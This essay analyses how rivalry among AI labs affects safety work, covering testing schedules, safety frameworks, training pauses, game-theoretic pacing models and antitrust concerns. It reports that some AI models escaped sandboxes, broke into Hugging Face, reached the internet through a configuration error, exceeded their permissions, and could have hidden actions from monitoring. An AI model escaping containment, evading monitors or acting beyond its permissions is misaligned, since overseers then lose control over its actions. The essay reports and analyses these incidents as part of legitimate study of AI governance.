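The bidding also made it harder for other newcomers to become contenders. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion and grown to about 130 people. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of its founding members, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*, and OpenAI had hired others. By August, four of its co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Meta's attempt to rejoin the leaders therefore added one strong competitor while weakening another that might have joined them. The small number of leading labs can be a result of racing as well as a cause of it, because the labs with the most money can hire away the people a new rival would need.

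## Has close rivalry cost safety work at the labs?

Racing becomes a safety problem when a lab tests its models less, tells outsiders less about the results, or loosens its own rules on when to stop. Earlier launches and higher pay are not dangerous in themselves.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The most specific complaints are about how long OpenAI tests a model before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had sent launch party invitations before it knew the results. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but the schedule was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

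In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had six months for GPT-4 now had days to test new OpenAI models, and that some had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The paper's sources blamed competition, and the paper named Google, Meta and xAI among the rivals. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published new safety rules shortly after these reports.

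There is a more innocent explanation for part of the change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains those rules, says that reasoning methods let the company improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests to keep up. OpenAI launched nine main models between August 2025 and November 2026, and even two weeks of testing for each would add up to about four months. But automated tests are a poor substitute for human testing if skilled people need two months to find a dangerous capability.

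OpenAI was also the usual leader on the Epoch index in these years. In the patent-race models, a firm that is clearly ahead can relax, so OpenAI either did not feel safely ahead or was hurrying for the sake of customers and investors. The reports are good evidence that competition shortened testing, but they don't show whether the closeness of the rivals or their number mattered more.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

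Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to be open about such tests.

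Publishing a safety report late is less serious than skipping a test, but for three weeks people were using a model whose safety results outsiders could not examine. Google did not mention competitors in its explanation, so the timing is the only evidence for blaming rivalry.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Written rules are better evidence than timing because they state how a lab intends to respond to its rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

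A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

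The reasoning is that refusing to give dangerous help prevents less harm if people can already get it from a rival's model. Suppose safeguards were graded from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 if it concluded that this added little to the total risk. Two labs with the same rule could not push each other's safeguards to the bottom, since each would have to stay above the other, but a third lab without the rule could lead both to weaken theirs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

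OpenAI's safety advisers also consider rivals in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. They weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models along with the OpenAI model's own capabilities, threats and protections. The conditions in the marginal-risk section do not apply to that comparison.

Whether the clause is triggered depends more on the number of labs than on how close they are, because one careless rival is enough and a larger field is more likely to contain one. Closeness mainly affects when the clause is triggered, since a lab six months behind would reach the dangerous level six months later.

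### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic promises to delay for its sake only in certain competitive positions.

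These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress into a single year what would have taken two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | What it knows about its rivals | Its commitment to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | none will soon have a highly capable model | until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
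| Not clearly ahead | all those with such models, or about to have them, are careful | until its own precautions match theirs |
| Not clearly ahead | at least one may not be careful | none |

The commitment in the first row requires Anthropic to delay only while it has a significant lead, so a close race is itself a reason not to stop. Delaying also uses up the lead. The policy does not define how long a significant lead is. If it were three months, a lab nine months ahead might have to wait up to six months, while a lab two months ahead would not have to wait. The leading labs have usually overtaken one another within weeks, so this commitment would seldom apply.

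Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it was ahead, which is hard to get while rivals keep their best models private. Without that evidence, it has no duty to delay under the first row.

The number of rivals matters in the second row because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every rival, and that is easier to get for two rivals than for seven. This part of the policy supports the common view that restraint is easier among a few rivals.

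Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk, but that lab also continues its safety research, which Anthropic fears it could not do.

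Rivalry was not the only motive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could force the company into a very costly response. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer than it was.

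In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the table does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps both this addition and the clause about a significant lead. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to pause when competition is close but does not require it to.

### OpenAI's first pause

That July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident tested how a lab behaves when it is level with its rivals. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, until it had built safer ways to do them.

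OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the suspension on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown, the break-in and the abilities of its next model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own framework committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. But *Path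 to Astra* says that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems, so the break-in is the more convincing explanation for the pause.

No regulator seems to have forced OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plan. Pressure from staff may have played a part. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If so, competition for researchers may have made OpenAI more careful, since unhappy staff could easily find work at a rival.

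Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI thus stopped some of its training while its closest rival was publicly declining to do so. Their different commitments may help explain this, since OpenAI's rule required a halt at a fixed level of danger, while Anthropic's promise depended on its lead. But the incidents also differed. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems because staff had accidentally given them an internet connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out.

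### The second pause and the model OpenAI dropped

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time plainly because of the incident. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

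During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training systems off from the live internet.

Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

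OpenAI conceded in August that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. It now estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Safety work had fallen behind the models' abilities. Competition gives a lab a reason to spend less computing on monitoring, but neither OpenAI nor the reviewers blamed competition for the gaps.

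OpenAI also gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to wait. Even so, the company went without an update to its best model while Anthropic and Google were launching theirs, which makes this the strongest evidence of restraint under close competition.

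### Anthropic's and Meta's smaller delays

Anthropic disclosed in a post of 31 August 2026 that, in response to incidents of its own, it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than a general pause, so they don't contradict what Anthropic had said earlier that month. It released Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

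In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Meta was also about six months behind the leaders, which makes its delay weak evidence of how closely matched labs behave.

### Did OpenAI lose its place?

OpenAI did not lose the lead because of the first pause. It released GPT-6 Astra, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and the model went to the top of the Epoch index.

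OpenAI had fallen behind by November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 held the record with 174 points, eight more than GPT-6 Astra had scored. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a complete halt in progress for that long would lower a score by about one point, so the pauses alone cannot explain the gap. The missing GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered more, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have scored. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Kan and colleagues soon ranked it first on their set of professional tasks.

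In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They give no figure, and they had a reason to stress the loss because they were arguing for shared standards. But OpenAI had also written in August, when it was defending its own safety work, that stricter security had been very expensive and had delayed research. The claim is credible, although the rankings suggest that the loss was temporary.

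### Haste among structural biologists

The labs' records are too few and too private to show how competition usually affects careful work. The best outside evidence comes from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database that shows when each team collected its data, when it finished, and how good the result is on objective measures such as how finely it resolves the structure.

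Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this database in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would receive. Directly comparing crowded and uncrowded projects would have been unreliable, because hard proteins might attract different teams and also take longer. They measured competition by how many teams deposited structures of the same protein at around the same time. They measured speed by the time from collecting data to depositing the result, and quality by the database's own measures.

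More promising proteins attracted more teams, and those teams finished sooner and produced worse structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose job was to produce structures rather than to publish first. That difference is the best reason to think competition lowered the quality, because proteins that were simply harder to study should have given both groups similar trouble.

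This is strong evidence that a race to be first can make careful people hurry, but it does not support the idea that people hurry more when they have fewer rivals. In Hill and Stein's theory, a valuable project draws in more teams, and each then fears that another will publish first. But the prize and the number of teams grow together, so the study can't show what would happen if half the teams left and the prize stayed the same. A poor protein structure also harms its makers less than an unsafe AI model might harm a lab.

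*Scooped!* (2025), another study by Hill and Stein, found that teams beaten to publication still received about 45 per cent of the citations that the two papers earned between them, so the race is not winner-take-all. The scientists they surveyed expected a larger loss. If leaders of AI labs also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, they may cut more safety work than their real competitive position justifies.

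### Closeness, number or neither

Only the clause in Anthropic's policy can be traced to close rivalry with much confidence, because the policy makes the commitment to delay depend on having a lead. The clause's effect on behaviour is still unproven. In August, Anthropic saw no need for a general pause, but it cited the strength of its safeguards, not the position of its rivals.

The number of developers explains OpenAI's marginal-risk clause better than the closeness of their rivalry does, because any one careless developer could trigger it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is revising the framework, so the clause may be changed or dropped. The shortened tests are evidence of pressure from competition in general. To separate the effects of number and closeness, one would need to know how long OpenAI tested each model and how far ahead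 it believed it was at the time.

Neither had much to do with the pauses. Incidents and alarming test results caused them, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level. The pauses are therefore evidence that close rivals can stop, though most of them began only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI came closest to taking a precaution in advance when it slowed Astra because of test results, and it released that model 27 days later.

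## Can a few rivals slow down together?

OpenAI paused on its own, and nothing obliged its rivals to follow. But firms that face the same few competitors year after year can sometimes hold back together without a formal agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it stops. Economists call this tacit coordination. In theory it is easiest in the smallest groups, which makes it the best reply to the claim that a few rivals race harder than many.

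### Why a small group has more to lose

Suppose n identical firms keep their prices high and share a total profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then start a price war that leaves everyone with nothing from then on. Let δ be the value today of a profit of 1 next period. Keeping the price high is worth

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)),

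while undercutting is worth 1. A firm therefore holds back if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A period here is the time rivals take to notice a defection and respond. The table's last column shows how long a period can be if firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year.

| Firms | Smallest δ that sustains restraint | Longest time a defection can go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.2 years |
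| 8 | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7 months |

A firm in a larger group has a smaller share to protect but could gain just as much by cheating. By this calculation, three labs could keep an agreement to slow down even if they took two years to detect cheating, while ten labs would need to detect it within about seven months.

The formula gives the conditions under which restraint can last, but firms may not achieve it even when those conditions hold. A permanent price war is also stable, because no firm gains by stopping while all the others are undercutting.

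### Two sellers and four in the laboratory

Experiments show what people do when both outcomes are possible. In the usual version, each player runs a firm and chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Restraint means producing less than one would like. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms earn the most together if each makes 25 units, for a profit of 1,250 each. If one cheats by producing more, it can raise its profit for that round by 12.5 per cent. With four firms, each should make 12.5 units and earn 625, but a firm that cheats can gain 56 per cent.

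Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion with two firms. Groups of three tended to produce what purely self-interested firms would produce in a single round. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced almost enough to drive the price down to cost.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. According to the review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found more restraint as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers in their sample. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 periods to see whether larger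 groups just needed more time to collude. Pairs slowly became more collusive, as in an earlier study, but no group of four sustained restraint.

These results support the common view that restraint is easier with fewer competitors, but they are less encouraging for the AI industry, because three labs have recently held first place and three-firm markets in the original experiment showed no restraint on average. However, players could not communicate in several of these comparisons, while the heads of AI labs can at least publish essays and reply to one another.

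### A prize large enough to end the truce

In the standard calculation, a party that cheats benefits for one period. A lab that broke a pause might gain far more if its lead let it take the whole market.

Suppose two firms each earn 1 per period and δ is 0.9, so restraint is worth 10 to each. A defector earns 2 now. In the next period it wins a prize worth W with probability q, and otherwise it gets nothing from then on. Restraint holds only if

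10 ≥ 2 + 0.9 × q × W.

Without the prize, the firms pass this test easily. With a prize of W = 50, restraint fails once q, the probability of winning it, is above about 0.18. With a prize of 500, restraint fails at about 0.018, so a slim chance of winning is enough for a lab to abandon restraint if it thinks the prize is enormous.

Having fewer firms still helps. If three firms shared the same total profit of 2, restraint would fail once q was above about 0.10. With ten firms, restraint would fail if there were any chance of the prize.

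Patience normally makes cooperation easier, but it helps much less when the prize is lasting. A prize worth 50 today could be a permanent income of 5 per period. A more patient firm places a higher value on both its share of the truce and that permanent income. Restraint therefore still fails if q is above 0.20, however close δ gets to 1. A long-term outlook does little to stop labs from racing if they believe that a lead could last.

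### Pacing when a disaster would ruin both

A lab should also consider what happens if racing for the prize goes wrong. Fudenberg and Koh included this risk in a model in September 2026, shortly after several lab leaders called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it passes that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up, because the overly capable system still exists.

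In the model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so only the fear of disaster can slow either firm down.

Suppose both firms start level, at exactly the capability that is still safe. If they pace, they both advance at speed g and never face any risk. If they race, they face a constant hazard λ. With a discount rate of r, the two outcomes are worth

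pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.34. Their general result divides the possibilities into three ranges.

| Hazard | In this example | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | level firms cannot pace permanently |
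| between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | both pacing and racing can last |
| above (1 − g)α | above 1 | pacing can last, but racing in every situation cannot |

The two limits differ because a leader loses less when its rival slows down too. A leader that slows down alone loses the full α on its own progress. If its rival also slows, the leader gets β back because it faces a weaker competitor.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. But if the rival would also pace, both would do better by holding back. Each firm in this range would rather pace if the other does too. Neither therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often use to describe the AI race, in which each side does better by defecting whatever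 the other does.

### Why the firm behind keeps racing

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed until it catches up. The risk depends only on the more capable firm's level, so the follower's progress raises its own profit without adding to the risk. The leader may stop and let its rival catch up, after which they pace together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing forever.

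In this model, permanent joint pacing begins when the firms are level, whereas the usual claim about patent races is that level firms try hardest. A large gap makes joint pacing harder, because the leader has to wait longer and give up more of its advantage. A trailing lab can race without breaking a truce if it slows down once it has caught up.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make it easier for rivals to slow down together. The firms also need to take the danger seriously, because evenly matched firms will always race if the hazard is low. A lab whose leaders think the risk is small would therefore be a poor partner even if it kept every promise it made.

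The model has only two firms, so we can't tell from it whether three or eight could do the same. It also assumes that firms care only about profit. This makes its result conservative, because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

### Hidden models

So far, the firms in the model can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also account for unreleased AI systems by making each advance visible only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the whole delay to build a lead. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the rival can no longer erase that lead.

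In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. The next table uses the same example, with a constant hazard and one unit of the model's time equal to one year.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | any delay |

These hazards are very large, since a hazard of 0.9 means about a 59 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and the delays would change with other assumptions. But real delays can be this long. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public, but it also lengthens the delay.

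Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track unreleased models. That would shorten the delay without forcing a lab to release anything.

### From a charter to an open letter

The oldest promise to stop racing is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says the company would stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within the next two years. This differs from pacing because one lab would join the other instead of both slowing down. When Anthropic took the lead on the Epoch index in November 2026, OpenAI released a competing model eight days later. The release didn't break the promise, because leading an index doesn't mean a lab is close to AGI, but it shows how little the clause restrains ordinary competition.

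In a 2023 passage quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models.

The idea gained wide support inside the labs only in July 2026. That month, staff at several of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that it drew more than 1,200 signatures within a day and that its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

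The letter asked for the means to slow down without committing anyone to do so. But John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed it because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is useful in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm paces only if it expects the other to.

Altman had also changed his position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that labs might have to pace development so society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

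### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
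- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Of the three steps, this one best fits Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, because a limit on speed does little if a lab can secretly exceed it.

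Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all backed the general direction the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, found that the four labs took nine hours to accept a slower pace. This is good evidence that a few rivals can reach a common position quickly, even when some of their leaders dislike one another. It is harder to say whether a larger group could have done so, but Zuckerberg, the head of a fifth lab, soon implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

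Agreeing in public required little of the labs, however. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any lab could already have slowed down whenever it liked, and listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles. Anthropic and Google both kept releasing new models that autumn.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It brought in Meta, which had stayed out of the September consensus, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. But the milestones that followed concern how each company checks itself.

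CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and officials agreed on 3 December that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models. Each company must also announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have reviewed its compliance.

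None of these milestones limits how fast a company can train models. They could still help with pacing later, because an auditor inside each lab might notice if the lab broke an agreement. Whether they do depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

### A second round in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pace the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If each generation took 90 days to build and depended fully on the one before, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 150–180 days.

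Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay.

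Altman and Brockman replied within hours with a different proposal. They wanted to set shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and to require each lab to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, noted that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

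The three labs agreed on the direction, but each had its own plan. These differences matter for tacit coordination because a lab can punish a defection only if it knows what counts as one. A 60-day wait is easy to define, but a limit on superhuman ability would need a measure that nobody has agreed on.

Anthropic's delay is some evidence of restraint in a close race, but a Tech Trenches post questions how anyone outside the company could confirm it. No outsider saw the original training date, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The post also mentions that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but rivals deciding whether to follow would still have to trust Anthropic about its length.

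### When restraint looks like a cartel

Firms have mostly used tacit coordination to keep prices up at their customers' expense, which is why competition law is hostile to it. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. An existing law that shelters joint research would give such a pact only partial protection.

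A lab that slows down by itself, hoping others will follow, faces less legal risk, because American courts generally require evidence of an agreement. But the line between acting alone and agreeing is uncertain. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

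Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that the complaint relies on the lab leaders' public replies to Amodei and traces the coordination to the July letter. When labs want to slow down together, public statements help each one expect restraint from the others, but lawyers can present the same statements as proof of a conspiracy. The complaint is only an allegation, but even an unsuccessful case could make labs more cautious about talking.

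In 2021 the European Commission fined German carmakers for agreeing not to outdo one another in cleaning diesel exhaust. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026) compares pacing to that case. A pacing agreement would differ in holding back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it. Still, the fine shows that an agreement about technology can break the law even if it never mentions prices.

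Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes rules for safety talks instead.

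Legislation would avoid much of the problem, because labs that obey the same law don't need to make an agreement with each other. Even the subscribers who sued say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law would also enforce restraint through a penalty instead of the threat of retaliation, so it would not depend on there being only a few labs. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the risk far more than one lab's restraint does.

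### Would pacing protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argues that compliance has a fixed cost, which large labs can afford and small developers cannot. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but more than the entire revenue of a start-up with $20 million.

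Rules that covered only the most advanced models would spare most small companies but would still burden a company trying to become the fourth or fifth contender. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slower pace. He accepts that competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

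The critics have a point about motive, but it may not settle the matter. Firms in the repeated game hold back because continued restraint is profitable, so a pacing arrangement might last if it protected the leading labs' profits but would be fragile if it cost them money every month. The same rule could therefore reduce the risk of a disaster and make customers pay more. How much more customers should pay for a lower risk is a political question, which is a reason for someone other than the labs to write the rule.

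A uniform waiting period would also tend to preserve the existing order, which suits whichever lab is ahead when it starts. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader instead gives up its advantage by waiting for the follower.

### Labs outside the group

A truce among three labs gives the others time to catch up. OpenAI's leaders worried about this in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year and the number of developers was growing fast. They thought stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

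The lag figures give a rough idea of how long the leaders could slow down before Chinese labs caught up. In September, Moonshot was about 5 points behind the leader on the Epoch index and DeepSeek about 7. If the leaders cut their progress to half the usual 14 points a year and the Chinese labs kept improving at the full rate, Moonshot would catch up in about nine months and DeepSeek in about a year. If the leaders stopped completely, both would catch up in roughly half the time.

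That estimate may be too short. Followers copy from the leaders, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did, and the leaders gained ground in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that races doesn't threaten pacing until it catches up, so the American leaders would need China's cooperation only by the time Chinese labs caught up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to two firms, but each country would probably take longer to discover the other's progress, because neither is likely to let in the other's evaluators. Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking talks with China. The controls could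 make Chinese labs take longer to catch up, but they may also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.
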